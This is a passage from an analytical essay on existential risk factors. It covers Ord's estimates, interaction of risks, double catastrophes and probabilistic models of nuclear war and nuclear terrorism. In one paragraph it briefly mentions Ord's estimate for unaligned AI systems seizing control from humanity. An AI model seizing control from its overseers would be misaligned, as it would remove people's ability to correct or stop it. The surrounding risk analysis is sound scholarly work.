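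Clare expected some of his numbers to change by a factor of ten with more research. Several of the academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model. They objected that it had no feedback loops, such as new weapons making governments more suspicious of one another, and that it left out rogue states, which might build terrible weapons of their own. The model still has an advantage over a single guess, because critics can see which step they disagree with. For example, someone who thinks new weapons would hardly ever end civilisation can change just the last row of the table, which removes nearly all of the estimated risk.

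### Which baseline, and whose numbers?

Nobody knows how low the risk of great-power war could go. The powers have avoided a direct war since 1945, but Clare thought the record was consistent with two explanations. Perhaps large wars have become less likely, because of trade or nuclear weapons or some other cause. Or perhaps the risk is unchanged and large wars were always rare. On the first view, governments have already done a good deal to lower the risk and might do more. On the second, the record is no evidence that anyone has lowered it at all, and the lowest achievable level may be close to the present one. The factor would then be small on Ord's formula even if war were extremely dangerous. (For AI, it isn't obvious that a baseline without the technology makes sense at all.)

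As with distrust of governments, the baseline depends on how the factor disappears. Great powers might stop fighting because they trust one another, or because one of them has conquered the rest. The risk of a permanent dystopia is surely higher in the second case. Clare noticed a related problem with disarmament. If a government that cares about the long-term future cuts its military budget to calm its rivals, it may make war less likely, but it also makes a worse government more likely to win any war that does break out. He gave the example of Britain and the United States before the Second World War, when rearming might have been right even if it made war more likely.

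The size of a factor also depends on how broadly it is defined, so an advocate can make almost any factor look large by widening its definition. In a comment on Clare's post, Stefan Schubert pointed out that if most of the risk comes from future weapons, the countries that matter are those that will have such weapons, and some of these may be fairly small, such as Britain, France or Israel. A factor called "war between states with advanced weapons" would then contribute more than "great-power war", and one called "human conflict" would contribute more still.

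It can also be unclear what an estimate for a direct hazard includes. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post by MichaelA, asks what Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI covers. It might cover only AI systems that seize control from humanity, or it might also cover people who misuse AI, or AI that unintentionally destabilises nuclear strategy. In the last case, AI would be a risk factor for nuclear war. If Ord's figure already included this, an analyst who added a separate figure for AI as a risk factor would count the same danger twice.

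Ord wrote that his estimates should show the right order of magnitude, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". MichaelA found this surprisingly precise for such a subject, and thought that even the order of magnitude might remain uncertain after years of study. Some conclusions would hold even with an error as large as Ord allows. If his figure for great-power war were three times too high, the true one would be 1 in 180, still more than five times his figure for a direct climate catastrophe. His ranking of war above climate change as a risk factor is much less secure, because his range for climate change goes up to 1 per cent and his figure for war is only 1.7 per cent.

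In *A critique of The Precipice*, four members of a "red team" challenge organised by Training for Good said they believed that Ord's estimates rested on his intuition, his general knowledge and the opinions of experts. They cited Philip Tetlock's finding that experts often predict political events less well than simple rules do. They also argued that there was no evidence that forecasts help more than about five years ahead, and that nobody can check a forecast of an existential catastrophe in time to learn from it. The four disagreed about whether rough numbers were better than none.

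The red team was right that no track record supports these estimates, and an extra decimal place in any of them would be meaningless. But people who refuse to estimate still have to decide what to work on, and they will do so using an unstated ranking. Explicit numbers at least make it possible to see when people disagree about whether great-power war is ten times as important as asteroids or a tenth as important. The red team suggested putting more effort into resilience, through secure supplies of food and water and means of recovery, which would help against many dangers whatever their probabilities. That is sensible, but how much to spend on resilience still depends on how likely those dangers are.

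### Ord's warning

Ord feared that people would use the concept to relabel their favourite causes, and that the field might grow larger but too diffuse. But he also said in the interview that, without the concept, people who work on existential risk were too insular and thought too much in terms of separate dangers.

Estimating the size of each factor only partly removes the temptation to relabel, because a single project may barely change even a large factor. If a peace project eliminated one thousandth of the contribution of great-power war, it would lower the total risk by 1 in 60,000 on Ord's figures. A project that eliminated a hazard of 1 in 60,000 would do as much good, but finding people and money for it might be much easier or much harder.

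The size of a risk factor has to be considered alongside how easily people can reduce it and how many are already trying. The red team complained that Ord had hardly tried to estimate how easily risks can be reduced. He fell back on a rule that if nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, the world should divide its resources in proportion to what each contributes to the total risk. The red team could find no proof of this rule in Ord's book or in what they took to be the rule's original source. The rule is also hard to apply to risk factors in practice, because contributions that overlap can't simply be used as shares of a budget.

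The red team's other objection, which is close to Ord's own warning, is that his chapter offers several ways to judge how important a risk is, with no agreed way to combine them. If someone favours work on AI because of the high probability of the risk, someone who favours work on nuclear war can reply that it may come sooner and is a serious risk factor even if it doesn't end humanity directly. The red team worried that a nuclear-industry lobbyist could choose whichever test suited him, though they counted the idea of risk factors among the chapter's strengths.

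Ord kept the idea because dropping it would have left out a large part of the risk. He estimated that great-power war contributed much more to the risk than all natural hazards combined, including volcanoes and asteroids.

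## What makes a risk factor a multiplier

A risk factor is literally a multiplier if it increases a risk in proportion to the existing risk, so it has no effect where the risk is zero. An additive factor increases the risk by the same amount whatever the existing level. For example, if a dispute over water adds 2 percentage points to the chance of war between two countries, a 2 per cent chance rises to 4 per cent and a 20 per cent chance rises to 22 per cent. If the dispute doubles the chance instead, the 2 per cent chance still rises to 4 per cent, but the 20 per cent chance rises to 40 per cent. Writers on risk often use "multiplier" more loosely, for any condition that makes things worse.

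The term "threat multiplier" refers only to the number of threats that a factor worsens, so such a factor may either add or multiply.

### Adding and multiplying

Nobody can tell from one factor alone whether it adds or multiplies. Take the village at the edge of the forest again, with invented numbers for the chance that it burns down in a given year:

| | Full fire brigade | Short-staffed brigade |
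|---|---|---|
| Forest cleared of dead wood | 2% | 4% |
| Dead wood left lying | 4% | 10% |

When the brigade has a full crew, the dead wood raises the risk from 2 per cent to 4 per cent. This could mean that it adds 2 percentage points or that it doubles the risk. The two interpretations give different results only when the brigade is also short of crew. *Interaction* is the amount by which the factors' joint effect differs from what their separate effects predict, and that prediction can be made by adding the separate effects or by multiplying them.

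If the factors simply added, the risk with both would be 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 per cent. It is 10 per cent, so the interaction on the additive scale is 4 points. If each factor doubled the risk, the two together would give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 per cent. The actual risk is higher than that too, by a quarter. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give the general formulas. Let p₀₀ be the risk with neither factor, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the risks with one of them, and p₁₁ the risk with both:

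additive interaction = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 10 − 4 − 4 + 2 = 4

multiplicative interaction = (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁) = (10 × 2) / (4 × 4) = 1.25

There is no interaction if the first comes to 0 or the second to 1.

Two factors tend to multiply when they act on successive steps of the same route to harm. For a village to burn, a fire has to reach it and the fire brigade has to fail. If those chances are normally 10 and 20 per cent, the risk is 2 per cent. If dead wood doubles the first chance and short staffing doubles the second, the risk rises to 8 per cent (20 per cent of 40 per cent). The risk is higher still if the two factors make each other worse. For example, if dead wood also feeds fiercer fires and a small crew fails against half of them, the risk is 10 per cent. Factors on separate routes add instead. A badly kept gas depot with a 2 per cent chance of burning down the village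 adds close to 2 percentage points to the risk, whether or not there is dead wood in the forest.

The formula that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues used for extinction, p = c × g × e, multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, so the effects of two factors that weaken different layers of defence multiply even if neither factor affects the other. Baumann's guess that several risk factors together would be disproportionately bad could also be true without any special synergy. For example, if four factors each double a risk of 1 per cent, any one of them raises it to 2 per cent and all four raise it to 16 per cent.

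### Which scale to use

The same interaction can be positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative one. VanderWeele and Knol cite a lung cancer study in which the risk was 0.11 per cent for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.67 per cent with asbestos alone, 0.95 per cent with smoking alone and 4.5 per cent with both. Adding the separate effects predicts a risk of about 1.5 per cent for people with both exposures, and multiplying them predicts about 5.8 per cent. The observed 4.5 per cent is higher than the additive prediction and lower than the multiplicative one.

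If a city can afford to remove asbestos from only some of its homes, it should start with smokers' homes, because on these figures removal would prevent about 36 cases per thousand smokers and about 6 per thousand non-smokers. An official who compared risk ratios instead would mistakenly start with non-smokers' homes, because asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by 6.1 and a smoker's by 4.7.

The multiplicative scale is convenient because standard statistical software reports it by default. Reviews of medical trials have also found that ratios vary less than differences from one study to the next, though VanderWeele and Knol weren't sure how much of this was due to statistical power. If ratios really are more stable, they are a better basis for using evidence about small wars to guess about large ones. But an analyst deciding what to prevent needs the number of cases, which the additive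 scale gives. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work in epidemiology favours the additive scale, partly for this reason. Practice has been slower to change. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, of which 61 per cent looked for interaction but only one reported it on the additive scale.

They also point out that if two factors both have any effect, they must interact on at least one of the scales. Saying that two risks "interact" is therefore almost uninformative unless the scale is specified. This affects the popular idea of a *polycrisis*. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungary's battery industry, repeats a common definition in which crises in several systems are causally entangled, so that their combined harm exceeds the sum of their separate harms. Harm greater than the sum is positive interaction on the additive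 scale, and any two factors that multiply will produce it. Causal entanglement is a stricter condition and harder to demonstrate.

A condition can also show where another factor does the most damage without being a multiplier itself. VanderWeele and Knol discuss a trial that gave housing to homeless adults to keep them out of hospital. If the housing worked best for those with part-time jobs, a city would know whom to house first. But finding jobs for the others might not make the housing work better, because having a job may only be a sign of better mental health.

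### Contributions that don't add up

When the village has both problems, clearing the dead wood lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, a reduction of 6 percentage points. Hiring firefighters instead also lowers it by 6 points. These reductions add up to 12 points, but doing both lowers the risk by only 8, because it can't fall below 2 per cent. The excess of 4 points is the additive interaction, the part of the risk that exists only while both factors are present. Removing either factor eliminates that part, so it is counted in both reductions.

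Either measure alone brings three quarters of the possible benefit, so a council that can do only one should choose the cheaper. Adding the second measure then saves only 2 points, and a council that budgeted for 6 would have overestimated its benefit. The council would make the opposite mistake if it judged clearing the dead wood only by its effect when the brigade is at full strength, since clearing would then appear to save just 2 points.

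Ord's measure has this property too. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he explained that each figure assumes all the other risk factors are still in place. If great-power war had already been abolished, abolishing another factor would no longer reduce risk by the amount given.

In medicine the totals can become absurd. Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, list eleven risk factors for heart disease in the European Union, including diet, blood pressure and tobacco. Added together, their attributable fractions come to 269 per cent. The usual remedy is to multiply what each factor would leave behind:

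combined fraction = 1 − (1 − AF₁) × (1 − AF₂) × …

For the heart disease figures, this formula gives about 97 per cent, which is at least possible. The formula assumes that the factors occur independently, although smokers are much more likely to drink. It also assumes that their effects multiply. In the village, each factor has an attributable fraction of 60 per cent, so the formula gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84 per cent, compared with the true figure of 80 per cent.

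A further complication is that one factor may work through another. Plass and colleagues give the example of low milk consumption, which the Global Burden of Disease study treats as harmful only because it leaves people short of calcium. The two together therefore do no more harm than the lack of calcium alone. Climate change and great-power war may overlap similarly. If some of Ord's 0.1 to 1 per cent for climate change comes from strained relations that end in war, that portion is already included in his 1 in 60 for war.

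Epidemiologists have proposed ways to divide a risk among the factors that contribute to it. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* considers five risk factors for cancer of the oesophagus whose attributable fractions add up to 115.8 per cent. Its method assigns 41.9 per cent of the deaths to the factors acting separately, about 33 per cent to combinations of them and about 25 per cent to other causes. Applied to the village's 10 per cent, the method would give 2 points to the background, 2 to each factor and 4 to the pair. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, instead put the factors in order and divide the total accordingly. In the village, whichever factor the council removed first would get 6 points and the other 2. Both methods produce shares that add up correctly, but neither shows how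 much a single measure would reduce the risk, which the council can read from the table.

### Common causes and cascades

A drought can make a forest fire more likely and also empty the village well. It is then a common cause of two threats that occur together, though neither leads to the other. In a *cascade*, one event causes the next, as when the fire burns through the power line, the pumps stop, and the taps run dry. Someone who knows only that the villagers lost their homes and their water in the same week can't tell which happened. Burying the power line would prevent the water loss in the cascade, but it wouldn't refill a well emptied by drought. *Hosting is not capturing* gives examples of cascades between countries, such as a pandemic that becomes a supply shock and a war that becomes an energy shock.

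Disasters coincide more often when they share a common cause or when one triggers another. If two independent disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a century, both happen in one century in 10,000. If they can happen only when a common cause is present, the cause is present in one century in ten, and each disaster then has an independent 1 in 10 chance, each still has a 1 in 100 chance overall, but both happen in one century in 1,000. In a cascade where the first disaster has a 1 in 100 chance and triggers the second in half of cases, both happen in one century in 200.

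If the second disaster's overall chance stays at 1 in 100, the average number of disasters per century is the same in every case. Correlation then changes the average harm only if the disasters interact, meaning that two together do more damage than the same two would centuries apart. For example, a village that could rebuild after losing either its homes or its water may be abandoned if it loses both.

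Modern technology could create new common causes of failure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated if essential institutions come to depend on the same AI models or infrastructure. For example, two banks that run the same faulty model might fail on the same morning, which would rarely happen if they used different software.

### Ord's argument against double catastrophes

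Some people doubt that climate change or a pandemic could destroy humanity's potential by itself, but worry that two disasters could do so together in a "double catastrophe". Ord said in the interview that it was hard to make this argument work. If two independent disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a century, both will happen in the same century only once in 10,000 centuries. That is too rare to add much to the total risk, which he put at 1 in 6.

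If anything, Ord's figure is too high, because it includes any two disasters in the same century, even if the second comes eighty years after the first, when the survivors have had time to recover. If the dates are random, only about 19 per cent of such pairs will fall within ten years of each other.

Ord also sketched what he considered the best version of the argument, which starts from more likely events. If each has a 1 in 10 chance per century, both happen in one century in 100, and he still thought it hard to make the combination likely enough. That conclusion seems hasty, because if two moderate disasters were as bad together as one severe disaster, a 1 in 100 chance of the pair would matter as much as a 1 in 100 chance of the severe one. The weakness in this objection is that most pairs of moderate disasters probably aren't that bad.

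Ord's example of extreme warming, with its 1 in 20 chance of making extinction from a natural pandemic ten times as likely, shows how small the numbers can get. The extra risk is

0.05 × (10 − 1) × 0.01% = 0.0045 percentage points

(This is more than the 1 in 32,000 calculated earlier because here 1 in 10,000 is the pandemic risk without extreme warming.) A mild stress that is almost certain to occur and raises a 10 per cent risk by a tenth, to 11 per cent, adds about 1 percentage point. That is more than 200 times as much as extreme warming adds. To match it, extreme warming would have to raise the pandemic risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5.

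Wiblin wondered whether people find double catastrophes convincing because detailed stories are more vivid, even though each added detail makes a story less likely. Ord thought this could well be right but was wary of the argument, because anyone who knows a little about cognitive biases can find one to explain away any opponent's view.

### Shocks that come together, and shocks that weaken

One reply is that disasters aren't independent. Ord accepted that correlation would help the argument, but doubted that climate change and pandemics were correlated enough. There is some evidence of correlation. Delannoy, Nyström and Rocha, in a chapter of *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025), report that several types of shock, such as floods, conflicts and disease outbreaks, increasingly struck the same country in the same year, especially between 1970 and 2000. They add that most risk management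 is still designed for one shock in one sector at a time.

This is good evidence that governments should plan for more than one emergency. It is weaker evidence that shocks are correlated, because coincidences become more common whenever shocks do. If floods and epidemics each strike a country one year in ten and are independent, they coincide one year in a hundred. If both become twice as frequent but are still independent, they coincide one year in 25. Better reporting could also increase the number of recorded coincidences, since many events go unreported, according to the chapter. Nearly all of these disasters were national, so other countries could help. An existential catastrophe would require shocks to coincide across most of the world.

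The other reply is that one shock can weaken the response to the next, even if it doesn't make the next one more likely. *Global systemic risk*, a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, describes how slow, long-term stresses can erode society's resilience to catastrophe. A government that has drawn on its reserves and its allies' goodwill in one emergency has less of both for the next. In the terms of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the first shock raises g or e for the next one. The damage may last for decades, so the two shocks needn't happen in the same decade.

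This reply answers Ord's arithmetic only if the second danger is large. If extreme warming with a 1 in 20 chance weakened governments so much that it doubled a 10 per cent risk, it would add half a percentage point of risk, over a hundred times as much as in the pandemic example. Ord's argument is therefore strong for pairs of rare events but much weaker when a rare event worsens a likely one. Nobody has shown that extreme warming would double any of the largest risks, but Ord said that few people had tried to work out such cases and that he was open to seeing the scariest ones anyone could put together.

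## Risk factors in the analysis of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism

Engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate the chance of a reactor accident that has never happened from the chances of the smaller failures that would have to come first. The method also identifies risk factors, because an analyst can change the chance of one smaller failure and see how much the chance of an accident changes. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a report that the US Congress requested, names a 1975 study of reactor safety as one of the method's first uses. A few researchers have since applied it to nuclear war, where the possible failures include those of people, such as presidents.

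### From a burst pipe to an overheated reactor

In a hypothetical reactor, the initiating event is a cooling pipe bursting, which happens once a century on average. The safeguards are two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the reactor, and a single switch that starts both.

In the fault tree, the reactor overheats if the pipe bursts and either both pumps fail or the switch fails. Suppose each pump fails one time in 20 and the switch one time in 2,000. Both pumps then fail together one time in 400, so the chance that cooling fails after a burst is about 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3 per cent. With one burst a century, that makes about three accidents per 100,000 years. (An *event tree* covers the same ground forward, starting from the burst and branching at each safeguard.)

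The 1 in 400 is too low if the pumps have a common cause of failure, such as a careless mechanic who services both.

Reactor analysts rank the parts by importance, and two of their measures give opposite results here. *Birnbaum importance* is the probability of the accident if the part has failed, minus the probability if it works. *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of the accident's probability that comes from combinations of failures that include the part.

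| Part | Chance of failing | Birnbaum importance | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pump | 5% | 5 points | 83% |
| Switch | 0.05% | almost 100 points | 17% |

A failed switch is a disaster, but the switch hardly ever fails. A perfect pump would therefore prevent far more accidents than a perfect switch. (The shares overlap, so they add up to 183 per cent.)

When failures are rare, the Fussell-Vesely measure is nearly equal to the attributable fraction. Multiplying a part's Birnbaum importance by its chance of failing gives the number of percentage points by which a perfect part would lower the chance of system failure, which is Ord's measure if the part's failure can be eliminated. A risk factor can therefore be large because it is common, like a bad pump, or because it is very dangerous when present, like a broken switch. For nuclear war, an international crisis is closer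 to the second kind.

### False alarms and the people who believe them

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) applied the method to a war that starts by mistake. In its fault tree, American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. The model excludes deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches. The figures here come from the June 2013 preprint.

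They described the American warning procedure and assumed that the Russian one was roughly equivalent. If one kind of sensor, either satellites or radar, detects a possible missile, officers hold a Missile Display Conference. If the other kind confirms it, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they bring the president into a Missile Attack Conference, and he must decide before the warheads can disrupt a coordinated reply. He has half an hour at best if the missile was launched from the other country, and may have no time if it was launched from a submarine near the coast.

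The public data on false alarms cover only 1977 to 1983. In each of those years, American officers held between 43 and 255 display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one alarm in the United States or Russia that had led a leader to consider firing. It happened in January 1995, when Russian radar crews saw a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile, and President Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to authorise a launch. Norway had announced the flight, but nobody had told the radar crews.

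Warning officers are more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis. In calm times, satellites and radar normally both have to indicate an attack. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that American warning officers in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough. During a crisis the intelligence is already alarming, so a fault in one sensor could supply the second sign. Officers might even count a failed sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs could have disabled it.

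False alarms can be easier to dismiss when international relations are calm. In 1960 a new radar system in Greenland wrongly identified the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack, with "99.9 percent certainty". Officers dismissed the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York.

The chance that a leader who receives a serious false alarm will launch is the hardest number to estimate, because no leader ever has. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for the false alarms that had passed without a launch. After one false alarm without a launch, this method still gives an average probability of one in three.

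They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. In the base case, leaders might believe an alarm at any time, and in the alternative they would believe one only during a crisis.

| Annual chance of a mistaken launch | Base case | Only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Range containing 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
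| Median if both countries keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both countries take their missiles off alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The ranges are very wide, and history hardly narrows them. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without such a war would justify rejecting an annual chance above 8 per cent, but that rules out almost nothing in the table.

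The comparisons between policies are more useful. Taking both countries' missiles off alert half the time should roughly halve the risk, whether it is 2 per cent or 0.02 per cent, if missiles that are off alert can't be launched in response to a false alarm and neither side can tell when the other's are off alert. Moving the submarines gives leaders more time to discover a mistake, but a government that had promised to keep its submarines away could use them for a surprise attack.

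Crises account for about half of the mean risk in the base case. Barrett and colleagues thought the most likely rate was one crisis in 50 years, allowed for up to three, and assumed that each would last between 13 and 30 days. On average, crises would take up about 0.16 per cent of the time, so the risk per day would be several hundred times higher during a crisis than outside one.

Those assumptions also imply more than one mistaken launch for every three crises. That rate is hard to believe for false alarms alone, and it probably reflects the one-in-three starting point more than any evidence about leaders. Barrett and colleagues accepted that some of their probabilities were likely too high, but they thought the total could be too low because the model leaves out many ways for a war to start.

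When they assumed that false alarms had been rarer all along, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms did, because fewer harmless alarms leave less evidence that officers dismiss them. This effect is evidential, in Ord's sense, and wouldn't apply to a future repair. If engineers halved the rate of false alarms tomorrow, we would still have the evidence from past alarms, and the risk from false alarms should fall by about half.

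### A crisis that launches nothing

Invented numbers make the role of a crisis easier to see. Suppose one false alarm a year reaches national leaders, and crises fill 2 per cent of the time. The chance that leaders respond to an alarm by launching is 1 in 100 during a crisis and 1 in 100,000 otherwise. The annual rates of mistaken launches are then

in crises: 1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

at other times: 1 × 0.98 × 0.00001 = 0.0000098

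The total risk is about 1 in 4,800 a year, and about 95 per cent of it falls during crises, which take up 2 per cent of the time. A crisis fails the mechanism test because it does not lead to this kind of war unless an alarm goes off while it lasts. It passes the removal test because without crises the risk would be only 1 in 100,000 a year.

The formula for the attributable fraction gives the same 95 per cent, with p at 0.02 and a relative risk of 1,000. The attributable fraction for false alarms is 100 per cent, because there would be no mistaken launches without them. Governments can therefore reduce the risk by working on either crises or false alarms. Halving the time spent in crisis would cut the risk by nearly half, whereas making leaders ten times more sceptical of alarms in calm periods would cut it by only about 4 per cent.

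That advice depends on how likely leaders are to launch after an alarm in calm times, which nobody can measure. If they launched after 1 alarm in 5,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, calm periods would contribute half of the risk, much as in the base case of Barrett and colleagues. The example also assumes that alarms are equally frequent at all times. They may be more frequent when relations are bad, because governments then hold more military exercises, which can look like preparation for an attack.

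### Fourteen ways to start a nuclear war

In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to list every route to nuclear war and arrived at fourteen, including false alarms.

In six of the fourteen scenarios, a government knows that it is not under nuclear attack and decides to strike first. The decision may arise from a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting, and in each case the escalation may be deliberate or unintended. In the other eight, a government wrongly believes that another state has attacked it. Four of these start with a real nuclear explosion that wasn't an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb. The other four start with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a rocket launch, human error or faulty equipment.

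The annual rate of nuclear war is the sum of the two branches:

rate = (threats × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (false beliefs × chance that a false belief leads to a launch)

Here "threats" and "false beliefs" are the numbers of each per year. Baum and colleagues argued that tension between nuclear powers tends to raise all four quantities, whereas better radar helps mainly with the second branch. Tension is thus a risk factor for every route, and its effects multiply in this model, so if it doubled each of the four quantities, the rate of war would quadruple. They identified two other influences that affect routes across the list, the reliability of weapons and warning systems and the strength of the norm against using nuclear weapons. The norm matters less once someone has set off a bomb.

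Only three of the fourteen routes involve deliberate escalation, which is what deterrence is best suited to prevent. Baum and colleagues thought this raised questions about how reliable deterrence is. It does, but the number of routes doesn't measure how much risk they carry. The three deliberate routes could account for most of the danger, and an analyst could easily turn the other eleven into twenty by dividing them more finely.

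A dataset of 60 historical incidents, including the one actual nuclear war, the Second World War, shows how often events have started along each route to nuclear war. In one incident, during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a bear set off an intruder alarm in Duluth, Minnesota. The alarm wrongly sounded as the launch signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and bomber crews had nearly taken off by the time anyone corrected the mistake. Two of the routes, unintended escalation from a proxy war and an accidental explosion on foreign soil, had no incidents.

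Baum and colleagues gave no total probability of nuclear war because they thought it would require "considerable guesswork" and would probably be badly wrong. Past incidents show how often things began to go wrong, but estimating the total also requires judging how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree about that. For example, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped him. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov had helped to calm the captain, but that they had never been close to firing the torpedo on purpose.

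The set of incidents is also uneven. Baum and colleagues expected that they had found a larger share of the American cases, because the United States is relatively open and well studied, and a smaller share of those connected with terrorism.

### Weak security and nuclear terrorism

Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, built a model of nuclear terrorism in 2006. It begins with the number of groups that want a nuclear weapon and how often they try to get one or the material for it. They may steal it as outsiders, recruit an insider, buy it on the black market or receive it from a government. If an attempt succeeds, the group must still turn what it has into a working bomb, deliver it and set it off. Bunn multiplies the chances of success at each step along a path, then adds the results for all the paths to get the risk.

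According to Baum and colleagues, Bunn's illustrative figure was 0.034 attacks a year, which he offered as a reasonable estimate, not a definitive one. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in a decade is about 29 per cent. In a survey of security experts run for the US senator Richard Lugar, the most common estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack in the next decade was about 5 per cent. Barrett and colleagues suspected that the survey's design had made even those answers too high.

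In this model, poor guarding of fissile material is a risk factor because it raises the chance that a theft succeeds. If 60 per cent of successful bombs would depend on material from badly guarded stores, securing every such store would reduce the risk by at most 60 per cent, and by less if some thieves went elsewhere. Unlike failed reactor components, people can look for another way to cause harm, so importance measures from engineering tend to exaggerate how much any single defence achieves against them.

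The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the second report from the same committee, found that American officials usually assess the risk of nuclear war by studying how a rival government makes decisions, whereas for nuclear terrorism they focus on what material exists, how attractive it is to a bomb-maker and how well guards protect it. The Department of Homeland Security uses probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear terrorism, but leaves out insiders at nuclear facilities because other agencies cover them. That division may be sensible for an agency, but an estimate of the total risk has to include insiders.

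A terrorist bomb would be a direct hazard for the city it hit, and it could also be the initiating event of a war if the victim's government blamed another state. Barrett and colleagues estimated that this route would produce far fewer serious false warnings than ordinary errors do, with a median of 0.0006 a year compared with 0.01 for ordinary errors. They assumed that a terrorist attack would coincide with an international crisis only by chance, but terrorists who wanted to start a war could wait for a crisis before attacking.

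### The dispute over a number for deterrence

The engineer Martin Hellman has argued since at least 2008 that analysts should estimate how likely nuclear deterrence is to fail. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he pointed out that even a very rough estimate would be useful. The world could rely on deterrence indefinitely if the chance of failure were 1 in 100 million a year, but if it were 1 per cent a year, a child born today would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war in their lifetime.

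Hellman's main example was Concorde. Before July 2000 no passenger had died in a crash of the supersonic airliner, and by that measure it seemed perfectly safe. But its tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the fatal accident a tyre burst, a tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Hellman thought that an analyst who had looked at the partial failures might have grounded the fleet in time. He wanted analysts to treat nuclear near misses the same way.

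Hellman estimated the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year. He thought 10 per cent was probably too high, because the world had gone 66 years without such a war, and 0.1 per cent probably too low, because it would mean that deterrence could last about a thousand years. At the past rate, that period would include about fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis, and he doubted that the world could survive them all.

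Hellman's lower bound depends almost entirely on how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was. President Kennedy later put the chance of war in 1962 at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100. If such a crisis happens once every 66 years, Bundy's figure implies a risk from crises of about 0.015 per cent a year, well below Hellman's lower bound. Kennedy's implies 0.5 to 0.8 per cent, if by war he meant nuclear war. Hellman could reply that Bundy didn't know about the nuclear torpedoes, or about the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet troops had in Cuba to repel an invasion. That is a good reason to distrust Bundy's figure, but it isn't enough to calculate a better one.

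Some of Hellman's opponents think the probability of nuclear war is tiny. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence makes it extremely unlikely, and Scott Sagan responded by pointing to accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation. Baum and colleagues contrast Patricia Lewis and her co-authors, who thought that many incidents had come close to nuclear war, with Bruno Tertrais, who thought that none had since 1945. Waltz and Tertrais were in effect giving a probability close to zero rather than avoiding quantification, and they need evidence for it as much as Hellman does for his.

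Another objection is that nobody can defend any particular number. Hellman conceded part of this, since a cooling pump either works or has failed, whereas crises come in degrees and the risk depends heavily on how people behave. But he cited the former nuclear regulator George Apostolakis, who had seen engineers in one field after another gradually overcome their scepticism of the method. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because engineers can test a pump a thousand times but can't repeatedly test how a president behaves in a crisis.

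In 2023, the National Academies' committee concluded that comparisons of the risk under different options may be more useful to decision-makers than a figure for the absolute risk, and easier to explain to them. It thought Hellman's rough approach deserved more study but noted that nobody had tested it widely. The committee also warned that analysts generally need an absolute figure before they can calculate a relative one. Analysts can sometimes do without one. In the reactor example, halving the number of burst pipes halves the accidents from burst pipes, regardless of how often the pumps fail. But a government choosing between better radar and better diplomacy needs to know how much of the risk comes through each route, and the lack of data makes that hard to estimate.

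By 2024 the committee had found many American agencies that analysed particular pieces of nuclear risk and few that looked at the whole. One exception was a tool at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. The command's analysts judge, without calculating probabilities, how likely deterrence is to fail against each nuclear-armed adversary, and they update the assessment daily. But according to the National Academies, the tool does not cover minor conflicts, new technologies such as AI, or accidental and inadvertent launches, which include everything Barrett and colleagues modelled.

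The National Academies committee also found that officials often relied on intelligence reports and their own judgment, or planned for the worst or the most likely case. According to the committee, intelligence agencies assess adversaries but don't analyse how those adversaries interact with American plans. This gap is serious if the danger comes from two governments frightening each other.

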